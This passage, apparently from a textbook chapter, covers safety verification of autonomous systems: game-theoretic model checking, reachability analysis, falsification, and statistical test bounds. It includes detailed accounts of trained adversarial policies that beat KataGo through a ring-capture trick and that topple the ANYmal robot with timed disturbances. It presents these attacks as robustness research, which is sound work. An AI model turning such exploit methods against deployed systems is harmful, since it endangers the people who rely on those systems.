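The answer is p = 1/2 and v = 1/2. By tossing a coin, the robot passes safely half the time, whatever the person does. The person can also toss a coin to keep the robot from doing any better. The value of a game is the number that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) recall from classical game theory that every zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a value.

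The guarantee holds only if the person cannot see the result of the robot's coin toss. If the robot turns its wheels towards the north wall a second early, a hostile person can follow, and the guarantee drops to 0.

### When both want to pass

Most people in a passage want to get through, so both players now receive 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. The game is no longer zero-sum. Its natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The passage has three:

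- The robot takes the north wall and the person takes the south wall.
- The robot takes the south wall and the person takes the north wall.
- Both toss a coin.

With either of the first two, they always pass. If both flip coins, they pass half the time, but neither can improve on this without the other also changing, because the other's coin makes both walls equally good.

To reach 1, they have to agree on sides, for instance through a rule that everyone keeps right or through a shared signal. In a correlated equilibrium, each player gets a recommended move based on such a signal, and nobody gains by choosing a different move.

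Kwiatkowska and colleagues use an example of three cars at an intersection to show how much a shared signal can help. A car that gets through scores 5, a car that waits scores −5, and each car scores −10 if all three wait. Crashes carry a penalty of 100 or 1,000. The total score is highest when two cars with compatible paths drive and the third waits, but this always favours the same two. In the Nash equilibrium with the most equal scores, the cars nearly always wait, and each averages between −9.9 and −9.3. A shared signal that, like a traffic light, lets the pair drive half the time and the third car drive the other half raises every car's average to 0.

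### Stochastic games and PRISM-games

Real encounters take more than one move. In a stochastic game, the players move repeatedly, and their moves and chance together determine the next state.

Suppose that when the robot and the hostile person pick the same wall, they bump into each other with probability 0.1. Otherwise they stop in time and both choose again. Let v be the robot's probability of getting through without a bump. Different walls are worth 1 to the robot, and the same wall is worth 0.9v, because the game continues with probability 0.9. Tossing a coin is still the best strategy, so:

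$$v = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.9\,v$$

Value iteration solves such equations by starting with v = 0 and repeatedly putting the latest value into the right-hand side:

| Attempts allowed | Probability of passing without a bump |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.826 |
| 6 | 0.902 |
| No limit | 0.909 |

PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games, does this calculation for every state of a game. In each round it solves one linear program per state, like the one for the passage. An engineer could give it this property:

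$$\langle\langle \text{robot} \rangle\rangle\; P_{\ge 0.9}\,[\,\neg\text{bump}\;\,U\;\,\text{passed}\,]$$

The property means that the robot has a strategy with at least a 0.9 probability of passing without a bump first, whatever the person does. The property holds because 0.909 is more than 0.9, but it would fail with a limit of three attempts.

PRISM-games also outputs the strategy that achieves the value. In one case study, Kwiatkowska and colleagues analysed three users of a shared communication channel on which simultaneous messages interfere. They asked how one user could best send a message before a deadline if the other two worked against it. Under the computed strategy, the user sends at random times at first, which makes its message hard to block. Once the other users have finished or the deadline is close, the user sends immediately.

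The result for the passage depends on the 0.1 probability of a bump, which an engineer would have to estimate. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to accept a range for each probability and assume the worst value in it. If the probability of a bump lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the worst case is 0.2. The equation becomes v = 1/2 + 0.4v, so v = 0.833 and the property fails.

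### Games with neural perception

Value iteration requires a finite list of states, but a car's position varies continuously. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for agents that combine neural networks with symbolic rules. Each agent has a neural classifier that maps its continuous surroundings to one of finitely many percepts, such as "the other car is in cell 7". Symbolic rules then determine which actions the agent may take and how its internal state changes.

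The classifier divides the space into regions whose positions all produce the same percept. For a ReLU network, these regions have straight edges, so a program can compute them exactly. The program then has to divide them further, because two positions with the same percept can lead to different percepts after the same move.

In the parking case study, two cars drive in a 4 × 4 area, and each move covers 0.5 units. The classifier divides the area into 16 cells, each 1 × 1. A car that moves left from x = 1.2 reaches 0.7, which is in the next cell, but a car that moves left from x = 1.8 reaches 1.3 and stays in its cell. The algorithm therefore splits the cell at x = 1.5, and does the same along the other axis. The resulting 8 × 8 grid needs no further splits because every move takes one small square exactly onto another. All positions in a region have the same value, so one linear program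 per region is enough.

In the two-car game, the first car tries to park without a crash while the second tries to hit it. The cars can occupy 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations of squares, and the game has twice as many regions because the first car may be heading for either of two parking spots. A prototype program solved the game with a simple square-grid classifier in 46 rounds, which took 3,825 seconds (just over an hour). Yan and colleagues also computed the regions for a small neural network with ten hidden units, but did not report solving the game with it. Their stopping rule does not guarantee how close the result is to the true value.

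From some positions a crash is unavoidable, and the computed strategy then steers the car away from its parking spot to delay the crash. It does this because the researchers multiplied outcomes by 0.6 for every step into the future, so a crash penalized by 1,000 if it happens now is penalized by only 600 if it happens one step later. The strategy satisfies the stated requirement, but the discount gives delay more weight than most passengers would.

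*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) looks for equilibria instead of zero-sum strategies. In one example, two aircraft each have a collision-avoidance system made of nine neural networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units. Every second, the system gives the pilot advice, such as to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses an acceleration. Pilots may ignore the advice, and the model tracks how much they trust it.

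| Seconds until the aircraft meet horizontally | States, simplest trust model | Time to build | States, most uncertain trust model | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.06 s | 251 | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 836 | 0.6 s | 3,174 | 4.4 s |
| 4 | 6,997 | 37 s | 36,639 | 1,497 s |

Finding an equilibrium took at most another 27 seconds. The program runs the networks only on states that the game reaches, so the size of the networks matters little. The main obstacle is the number of states, which grows by a factor of 8 to 13 with each additional second of game time. The results also cover only one exact starting situation, whereas reachability analysis covers a set.

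### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also uses a game, but the opponent is usually a disturbance such as wind or a slippery road. The controller tries to keep the system away from failure, and the disturbance tries to cause it. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, with zero or a negative number meaning that the system has failed. The value function is:

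$$V(x,t) = \max_{u}\, \min_{d}\, \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(x(\tau))$$

Here u is the controller's behaviour, d is the disturbance, and x(τ) is the state at a later time τ, up to a final time T. V is the closest the system comes to failure when the controller and the disturbance both play optimally. The unsafe set, the "losing set" that designers need for a shield, contains every state with V ≤ 0.

For the crossing robot, l is the distance d to the line when a person is on the crossing. Suppose full braking gives between 0.5 and 1 m/s², depending on the surface, and the disturbance picks the number. It will always pick 0.5, so the robot stops after v²/(2 × 0.5) = v² metres. If T is late enough for the robot to stop, this gives:

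$$V = d - v^2$$

At 2 m/s, every position within 4 m of the line is unsafe. This formula is a barrier certificate with the sign reversed. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis computes V, while an engineer has to guess or train a certificate.

Most systems have no such formula, so a program computes V on a grid of states. At the final time, V equals l. The program then works backwards in small time steps Δt, using f for the equations of motion:

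$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Big\{\, l(x),\;\; \max_{u}\min_{d} V\big(x + f(x,u,d)\,\Delta t,\; t+\Delta t\big) \Big\}$$

This works much like value iteration. It also produces a controller, because the best u at each state is the action that keeps the system safest. A shield can use this controller as its fallback.

Computation time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 grid points per variable, three variables require about a million points. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) needed at most two seconds for a grid of this size on a graphics processor. At the same speed per point, six variables would take up to 24 days, and a quadrotor's 12 variables would require 10²⁴ points. For larger systems, engineers can train an opponent instead of computing the best one, but the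 trained opponent may not find the most damaging attack.

### Controllers that misjudge their own state

The standard method assumes that the controller has access to the true state. Lin and colleagues drop this assumption for controllers that have already been designed. They combine the controller, the sensors and the state estimator into one system whose only inputs are the disturbance and the estimation error, and they treat both inputs as opponents. Because the controller is fixed, the calculation no longer maximizes over its choices and only searches for the worst disturbances and estimation errors.

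The guarantee holds only while the error stays within known limits. In one case study, a neural network estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from camera images, and the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centre line. Lin and colleagues set the limits using errors on test images. They proved that the aircraft would stay safe for 20 seconds from its starting position when the limits covered up to 99.68% of those errors. The proof failed at 99.7%, but their method found other controller settings that were safe with those limits. About one in 300 of the test errors still fell outside the limits, and the guarantee does not cover such errors.

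The other case study is a rover that drives between obstacles in the dark at 1 m/s. While its headlights are off, the possible error in its position grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction. Switching the lights on removes the error but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues analysed a conventional planner and a neural network trained to imitate it. With 100 grid points for each of three state variables and time, bounding the controllers' commands took about 30 minutes, and computing the value function took another 20 seconds. They used the results to derive a rule that switches the lights on only when the rover would otherwise risk entering the unsafe set.

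Testing the planner with 10,000 random runs from every state on the grid missed many unsafe states, probably because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a collision may need a series of errors in the same direction. On a simpler rover problem, NNV, a forward reachability tool, produced an unsafe set 1.9 times as large as that of the paper's method after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds, because NNV's approximation errors build up.

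### Overcautious machines

Choosing actions by what they guarantee against a hostile opponent can make a machine too careful. Suppose the robot can avoid the passage by taking a longer route, which always works but is worth only 0.8 because of the delay. This is better than the 1/2 it can guarantee against a hostile person in the passage. The robot would therefore take the longer route whenever anyone was in the passage, even though it could have passed nearly all of these people and scored 1.

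The aircraft study found a similar effect. When both aircraft followed equilibrium strategies, they reached a safe difference in altitude sooner than they would in a zero-sum analysis. In that analysis, the other aircraft works against separation, which real pilots have strong reason not to do.

One remedy is to forbid implausible moves, but this makes φ larger. In the crossing robot's proof, for example, people are not allowed to step out too late for the robot to stop. The other is to assume that people pursue their own goals and look for an equilibrium, but this gives much weaker protection.

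### Choosing an equilibrium

Many games have several equilibria, and a poor choice among them can lower the players' total payoff. Yan and colleagues give an example with two stages. One equilibrium of the second stage gives the players 0 and 8, and another gives them 5 and 2. Backward induction, the standard method, starts at the end of the game. If it always picks the equilibrium with the highest total, it chooses 0 and 8. The first player then expects nothing from that stage and avoids it, which leads to an ending where the first player gets 1 and the second player's loss can be arbitrarily large. If the second player gets −999, the total is −998, whereas choosing 5 and 2 would have given a total of 7.

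Their own algorithm starts with any equilibrium and improves it along one possible course of the game at a time, so the total never falls. They tried it on a parking game with 258 states and perfect perception. Backward induction sent one car to collect a bonus, which left it too little time to park. The new algorithm found a solution in which both cars park, and the improvement took at most 1.5 seconds.

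An equilibrium also depends on what the engineer assumes about other people's goals. In the example with three cars, Kwiatkowska and colleagues make one driver reckless by changing that driver's score for a crash involving all three cars from −1,000 to −4.5. Waiting for the other two scores −5, so this driver would rather crash than wait. In the best Nash equilibrium, the reckless driver goes first and the others wait, which lowers the total score from 5 to −5. A driverless car still using the original scores would follow the old equilibrium and enter the intersection at the same time as the reckless driver.

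### People who do not play equilibria

A distracted pedestrian doesn't work out an equilibrium, and a visitor may be used to keeping left. A Nash equilibrium ensures only that such people gain nothing by deviating, and it doesn't protect them or the robot if they do. If the robot always keeps right and the visitor keeps left, they choose the same wall every time.

The robot could hedge by keeping right with probability 0.8. It would then pass 80% of the people who keep right, and at least 20% of people whatever they do. Raising the first percentage lowers the second by the same amount.

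A better solution is to use an equilibrium only for decisions where a mistake is harmless. The robot can keep right by default, but drive slowly enough to stop before it touches anyone who walks along the same wall. The proof that it stops in time treats the person as a worst-case opponent and doesn't depend on any convention, so a wrong guess about the person delays the robot by a few seconds.

Engineers can also use data to model how people behave. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes a car that uses a neural network, trained on videos of pedestrians, to predict whether someone intends to cross. This approach assumes that the predictions are accurate enough, instead of assuming that people act rationally. Kwiatkowska lists supporting interaction with human decision makers among the remaining challenges.

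### Hidden information

Both studies by Yan and colleagues assume that each agent's strategy can use the complete state of the game, including exact positions. The parking strategy gives separate instructions for each small square, but the car's classifier reports only which of the 16 larger cells the car is in, so a car relying on its classifier alone could not follow the strategy.

An agent with incomplete information has to act on a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. Suppose a person has chosen one of two walls, and the robot's camera reports the choice correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both walls were equally likely at first, one report of "north" raises the probability of the north wall to 0.8. A second raises it to 0.94 and a third to 0.985. Each further report of "north" would raise it again, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs. The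 search through the planner's five states ended when no new states were left, but a search through beliefs may never end.

For some questions, no better method can remove this difficulty. One example is whether some strategy reaches a goal with a probability above 1/2 in a system with finitely many states, random events and incomplete observations. Without a time limit, this question is undecidable even when there is no opponent, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such system. Yan and colleagues note in their zero-sum study that no general methods exist for computing values and strategies in partially observable games.

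No single method can solve every case, because the general problem is undecidable, but many restricted problems remain solvable. A finite game with a limit on the number of steps can play out in finitely many ways. If nothing is random, the agent can track the set of possible states without using probabilities. A game with 20 states has about a million such sets, so a program can search them all. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) presents Verena, a tool for games in which a player with incomplete information must avoid bad states.

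Researchers can also hide information from only one side. In Kwiatkowska's example, the car has only its neural network's output about the pedestrian, while the pedestrian knows everything, including the car's beliefs. The pedestrian tries to cause a crash by choosing whether to cross or return to the pavement, and the car responds by changing its speed. The algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on the game's value and gradually brings them together, so engineers can stop it at any time and still have valid bounds. A hostile pedestrian who knows everything is more dangerous than one who is only hostile, so a guarantee against this opponent also covers real pedestrians, but it makes the car even more cautious. Kwiatkowska's method assumes that the game has a value, though she warns that games of this kind may not have one. In that case, the best outcome the car can guarantee is worse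 than the one the pedestrian can limit it to.

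## Searching for failures with simulators and trained opponents

When a system is too large for exact calculation, engineers can run it many times in a simulator and look for a run that fails. This method, called falsification, needs a good way to choose what to try next.

### Scoring near misses

The search is much faster if a program scores each run by how nearly it broke the requirement. Suppose the crossing robot must always stay at least 0.5 m away from people, which in temporal logic is □(d ≥ 0.5), where d is the distance in metres. The score, called the robustness of the run, is:

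$$\rho = \min_{t}\,\big(d(t) - 0.5\big)$$

A positive score means the robot met the requirement with that many metres to spare, and a negative score means it broke the requirement.

Suppose a person steps out 3 m ahead of the robot and stands still. The robot is travelling at 2 m/s, covers 0.2 m before its next decision, and then brakes at 1 m/s²:

| Seconds after braking starts | Distance d (m) | d − 0.5 |
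|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 1.43 |
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 2.0 (stopped) | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The lowest value is 0.3, so ρ = 0.3. If the camera network misses the person in one frame, the robot travels another 0.2 m and the score drops to 0.1. With two missed frames, the score is −0.1, a violation. A search program can follow the falling score towards more missed frames. It couldn't do this with a pass-or-fail test, which would return "pass" for both zero and one missed frames.

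"Eventually" works the same way with a maximum instead of a minimum, and longer formulas combine the two. One benchmark requirement for a wind turbine is that the blade angle never differs from its commanded value by more than 1.6 for longer than five seconds. Its score is the minimum over all times t of the largest value that 1.6 minus the difference reaches in the five seconds after t. If a requirement mixes metres with degrees, the engineer has to choose a scale for each, and a bad choice can make the search focus on the wrong part of the requirement.

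S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool, generates an input signal, simulates the system and scores the result. It can choose the next input by simulated annealing, which makes random changes, keeps those that lower the score, and occasionally keeps one that raises it so the search does not get stuck. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran it on an engine's fuel control, a wind turbine and a steam condenser, each with a traditional controller and a learned one. On average, 26 of 30 searches found a violation with the traditional controllers, compared with 18 of 30 with the learned ones.

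The lower number could mean that the learned controllers fail less or that their failures are harder to find. For the condenser, at least, S-TaLiRo still found violations with all four learned versions, but it needed 74 seconds on average instead of 0.2. Some of that difference may be the extra time needed to simulate a neural network.

Reachability analysis can narrow the search. A control program that takes one of three branches at each of ten steps can follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) groups such sequences and bounds the robustness score of each group. If the lower bound is positive, every run in the group is safe, and the tool discards the group. The falsifier then searches only the remaining groups. On a water tank and a car engine, this cut the time to find failures by up to 98%. The discarded groups are guaranteed to be safe only if the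 engineer has correctly bounded the error of the neural network that stands in for the physics.

### Opponents trained to win

A falsifier can also train an opponent that reacts to the system during the run. The strongest possible opponent plays a best response, the strategy that wins the most against one fixed policy. A policy's exploitability is what this opponent wins beyond the value of the game:

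$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\tau} w(\tau,\pi) - w^{*}$$

Here w(τ, π) is the average amount an opponent with strategy τ wins against policy π, and w* is what the opponent could guarantee against perfect play.

In the narrow passage, a hostile person can guarantee blocking the robot half the time, so w* = 0.5. If the robot takes the north wall 80% of the time, a person who always takes the north wall blocks it 80% of the time, and the robot's exploitability is 0.3. Suppose a training program finds a weaker opponent, which takes the north wall only 75% of the time and so blocks the robot in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of attempts. The engineer then knows that the exploitability is at least 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. A trained opponent's success rate always gives a lower bound of this kind, and better training can only raise it.

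*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, against trained opponents. These opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. This suggests that Solly improved, but the opponents were small networks, and stronger ones might have won more.

*NashDreamer* (2026) describes a way to detect when a search was too weak. An opponent can always copy the policy it faces, so its best response should do at least as well as the policy does against itself. If the trained opponent does worse, it was not trained well enough, and its low score is not evidence that the policy is hard to exploit. An opponent that passes this check may still be undertrained.

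### The attack on KataGo

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute an exact best response. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

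The opponents played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. When an opponent looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, though it had no access to the network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, because a new opponent learns little if it loses every game.

The first opponent led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. After the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the same opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

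They trained a second opponent against the patched program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It also works on the unpatched version:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and with ten million, a single move can take over an hour. Training the opponent took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the opponent generally plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

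Other networks share the weakness. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team studied the game records and then used the trick without computer help, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years without exploiting the weakness, as far as the researchers knew.

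Learning from self-play may explain part of this, since a player that never faces the winning reply to a position doesn't learn that the position is bad. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) measures the effect in Connect Four, a game small enough to solve exactly. A standard self-taught agent reached 814 positions in which the player to move was losing against perfect play. That player still won 117 of them because its opponent, the same agent, made a mistake.

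### Defending against trained opponents

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original opponent had lost all 50 test games against a new network. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's continued practice on ring positions. Another alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest opponent and then training a new opponent against the result. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.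 These are the results against newly trained opponents when the defended program used 65,536 search steps per move:

| Defence | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences helped, since the original attack still won 82% of games against the undefended program at a million steps. They also worked well against opponents that the program had already faced. But after the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new opponent with less than 5% of the defender's computation, and it won 81% of games at 512 steps, though only 4% at 4,096 steps. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and human players have little trouble defending against any of them. One attack on a KataGo network from December 2023 was entirely different. The opponent got the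 program to give away two stones for nothing and won 91% of games at 512 steps.

Testing a defence only against old attacks therefore shows little about how well it resists new ones. The developers could have reported a perfect score against the original opponent while a retrained opponent was winning about half its games. KataGo's website lists a strong new network from March 2026. The win rates above were measured on networks from 2022 to 2024, so they do not show how exploitable the new network is.

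### Making a four-legged robot fall

An opponent in Go can make any legal move, but an opponent for a walking robot needs realistic limits, because a hard enough push will knock over any robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained opponents against two learned controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg.

The first was a simple controller that walks without seeing the ground. The opponent could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction, roughly the weight of a 10 kg load. Four standard tests using random pushes of the same size never made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the trained opponent made it fall every time. Random tests can miss such failures because a fall can require a particular series of pushes, each timed to the robot's stride, which is unlikely to occur by chance.

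People did little better than the random tests. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and three succeeded. The fastest of the three needed four seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a trained opponent limited to the same kind of information and a similar reaction speed.

The second controller was much tougher. A version of it had walked through caves and tunnels for the winning team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government robotics competition. Here the opponent could change three things, each only gradually:

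- the speed command, by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction, and the turning command, by up to 0.5 radians per second
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3°
- small forces on the feet, up to 15 newtons.

None of these was enough alone, but any two together made the simulated robot fall. The opponent's reward also mattered. When the researchers rewarded the opponent only for lowering the controller's own training score, the robot walked badly but stayed upright. It fell when they penalised the opponent for every moment the robot survived and rewarded it for making the robot tilt, shake and overload its joints.

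The team repeated the attack on the physical robot, using only false orientation readings and speed commands because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the real robot lost its balance as the simulated one had, and an automatic stop was triggered to prevent damage. With errors of up to 2°, neither fell. The larger error is realistic, since the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3° during an ordinary walk on a flat indoor floor. This is good evidence that the weakness found in simulation is real, although the test covered only one controller and one kind of attack on flat ground.

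Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller, with the opponent present in 5% of the simulated runs. New opponents failed to topple it in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. In Go, by contrast, retrained opponents broke every defence. The robot's opponent had far fewer options, which may make a complete defence easier. But the team spent much less effort on attacking, so a longer search might still succeed.

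### From rare crashes to a crash rate

A trained opponent shows that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Importance sampling recovers the rate. The simulator makes dangerous events more common than they really are, and each crash then counts for less in the average:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in run } i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

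Here xᵢ describes what happened in run i, p(xᵢ) is its probability in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the simulator.

Suppose a person steps out too late at one crossing in 10,000, and the robot hits half of these people. The true crash rate is 0.00005. The engineer sets the simulator so that people step out late in half the runs. Each such run gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 1,000 runs, about 250 end in a crash, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 5% of the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need nearly seven million runs to be as precise.

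Driving is harder because the weight is a product with one factor for every decision that another road user makes. Over 100 decisions, factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.00003, while factors of 1.1 multiply to nearly 14,000. A few runs with huge weights can then dominate the estimate. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) changes the behaviour of surrounding cars only at moments that matter for safety, so the factor is 1 at all other moments. It trains the surrounding cars on those moments alone and reports that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The team also drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles.

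The estimate is only as accurate as p, the model of ordinary traffic. If people really step out late at one crossing in 5,000, the robot's true crash rate is twice the estimate, and adding more runs won't correct the error. The estimate also omits any event that the simulator never produces. If every simulated pedestrian wears bright clothes, it leaves out every crash with a person in a grey coat, and its small standard error does not reflect the omission.

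### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure shows only that none of the runs it tried broke the requirement in that simulator. The 1,000 harmless trials on ANYmal's simple controller show how weak this evidence of safety can be. An engineer can learn more by testing the search itself, for instance by planting a known fault in the controller and checking whether the search finds it. A search that misses the planted fault deserves little trust, though one that finds it may still miss others.

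A common objection to all this work is that simulators leave out the conditions that matter. The objection applies less to failures found in simulation, because engineers can try to reproduce them on the real machine, as Shi and colleagues did. When a search finds no failures, engineers have nothing to reproduce, so the result depends much more on how closely the simulator matches reality.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, measured how well failures can be predicted without running the robot. They studied two learned controllers for a robot arm that picks up and places objects. Instead of simulating physics, they used an image-editing model to alter real camera pictures, for example by adding a person or changing the lighting. They then counted how many edited pictures looked unfamiliar to the controller. Their prediction is:

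$$\text{success rate} \approx 1 - \text{share of edited pictures flagged as unfamiliar}$$

The threshold for "unfamiliar" is set so that the formula gives the right answer under normal conditions. If the arm normally succeeds 65% of the time, the detector flags 35% of ordinary pictures as unfamiliar.

In more than 500 trials on real hardware under 12 changed conditions, the predicted and actual success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one controller and 0.19 for the other. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one controller's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. The method correctly predicted that table height would matter more. An average error of 0.19 is too large for certifying a machine, but small enough for engineers to use the predictions to decide where to test first. Retraining on the three conditions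 with the lowest predicted success rates improved performance in them two- to sevenfold. However, edited pictures cannot reveal failures caused by a slippery object or a worn gripper.

A simulator's accuracy on recorded data is a less reliable guide. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined neural networks that predict how the ANYmal D robot will move, so that developers can train walking controllers inside them. Errors build up because each prediction becomes the input to the next. In one case, removing 30% of a network's weights preserved 90% of its predictive skill one step ahead but only 39% two seconds ahead, and a falsifier that looks for falls needs the longer predictions.

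Singh also retrained 18 copies of the published simulator on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced controllers that failed in a separate physics model. Running an existing, working controller inside each simulator gave a better indication of which simulators were useful. The networks' error estimates were also too small. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. Methods such as *RampoNN* need a trustworthy bound on model error and cannot simply take it from the network. Singh's physics model was also a simulation, so the study does not measure the gap to a real robot.

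Tests on hardware can also reveal harm that the simulated requirement doesn't cover. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), a standard learned controller completed 49 of 50 trips up and down stairs on a real robot, but the robot hit its lower legs on the stairs in 33 of the 50. A controller trained with more practice on risky situations completed all 50 trips without such a collision. A falsifier that scored only falls and completed trips would have rated the two controllers almost equally.

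## Statistical guarantees from samples

If engineers draw tests at random from the conditions of use, a run of successes can put an upper limit on the failure rate. A search that finds no failure can't provide this limit, because it doesn't draw its tests at random from those conditions. The simplest case of random testing is a fixed component and independent tests.

### Counting trials without a failure

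Suppose the crossing robot's camera network misses more than one person in 1,000. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a miss is then below 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, engineers need enough tests to make this at most 5%:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

If a network misses no one in 2,995 tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most one person in 1,000. In general, showing a failure rate of at most ε with this confidence takes about 3/ε tests without a failure. A rate of one in a million takes about three million tests, which is why claims about rare road deaths need so many miles of driving. The calculation doesn't depend on what is inside the network, so it works for a network of any size.

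If the engineers want to tolerate one miss, they need about 4,740 tests, and they have to choose this rule before they start. If they retrain the network after a miss, they have to test it on a new sample of images.

Each test should show a different person at a randomly chosen crossing and time, because successive frames from one street are nearly identical.

### Five misses in a row

At 2 m/s, the robot drives into the crossing if its camera network misses a person in all five frames after they step out. Suppose the network misses a person in one frame out of 1,000. If misses in different frames are independent, the probability of five in a row is (10⁻³)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵. If all five have the same cause, such as a grey coat, the probability can be as high as 10⁻³. A fleet that meets 1,000 occupied crossings a day would average one failure in nearly three billion years in the first case and up to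 one a day in the second. Tests on single frames cannot distinguish between the two cases.

A better test covers whole encounters, from the moment a person steps out until the robot stops, and counts five misses in a row as a failure. After 2,995 independent encounters without a failure, the engineers can put an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the probability of failure per encounter, without assuming anything about how frames depend on each other. This limit is far weaker than 10⁻¹⁵, but that figure came from assuming that frames are independent, not from the data.

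### Choosing among many networks

The figure of 2,995 is also valid only if the engineers chose the network before they saw the test results. Suppose they train 1,000 networks, each of which misses one person in 500, and run each on 2,995 tests. Each network has a 0.25% chance of passing without a miss, so on average two or three pass by luck. If the engineers pick one of these, their claim of "at most one in 1,000" is false.

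Training is a search of the same kind among far more candidates. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory gives bounds that allow for the search. "Approximately correct" means an error rate of at most ε, and "probably" means with confidence 1−δ. For a finite set H of candidates, the proof is short:

1. A candidate with an error rate above ε passes n tests with probability at most (1−ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
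2. There are at most |H| such candidates, so the probability that any of them passes is at most |H|e^(−εn).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound for every candidate that made no errors:

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With 1,000 candidates, a limit of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 9,900 tests, only about three times as many as for a single network.

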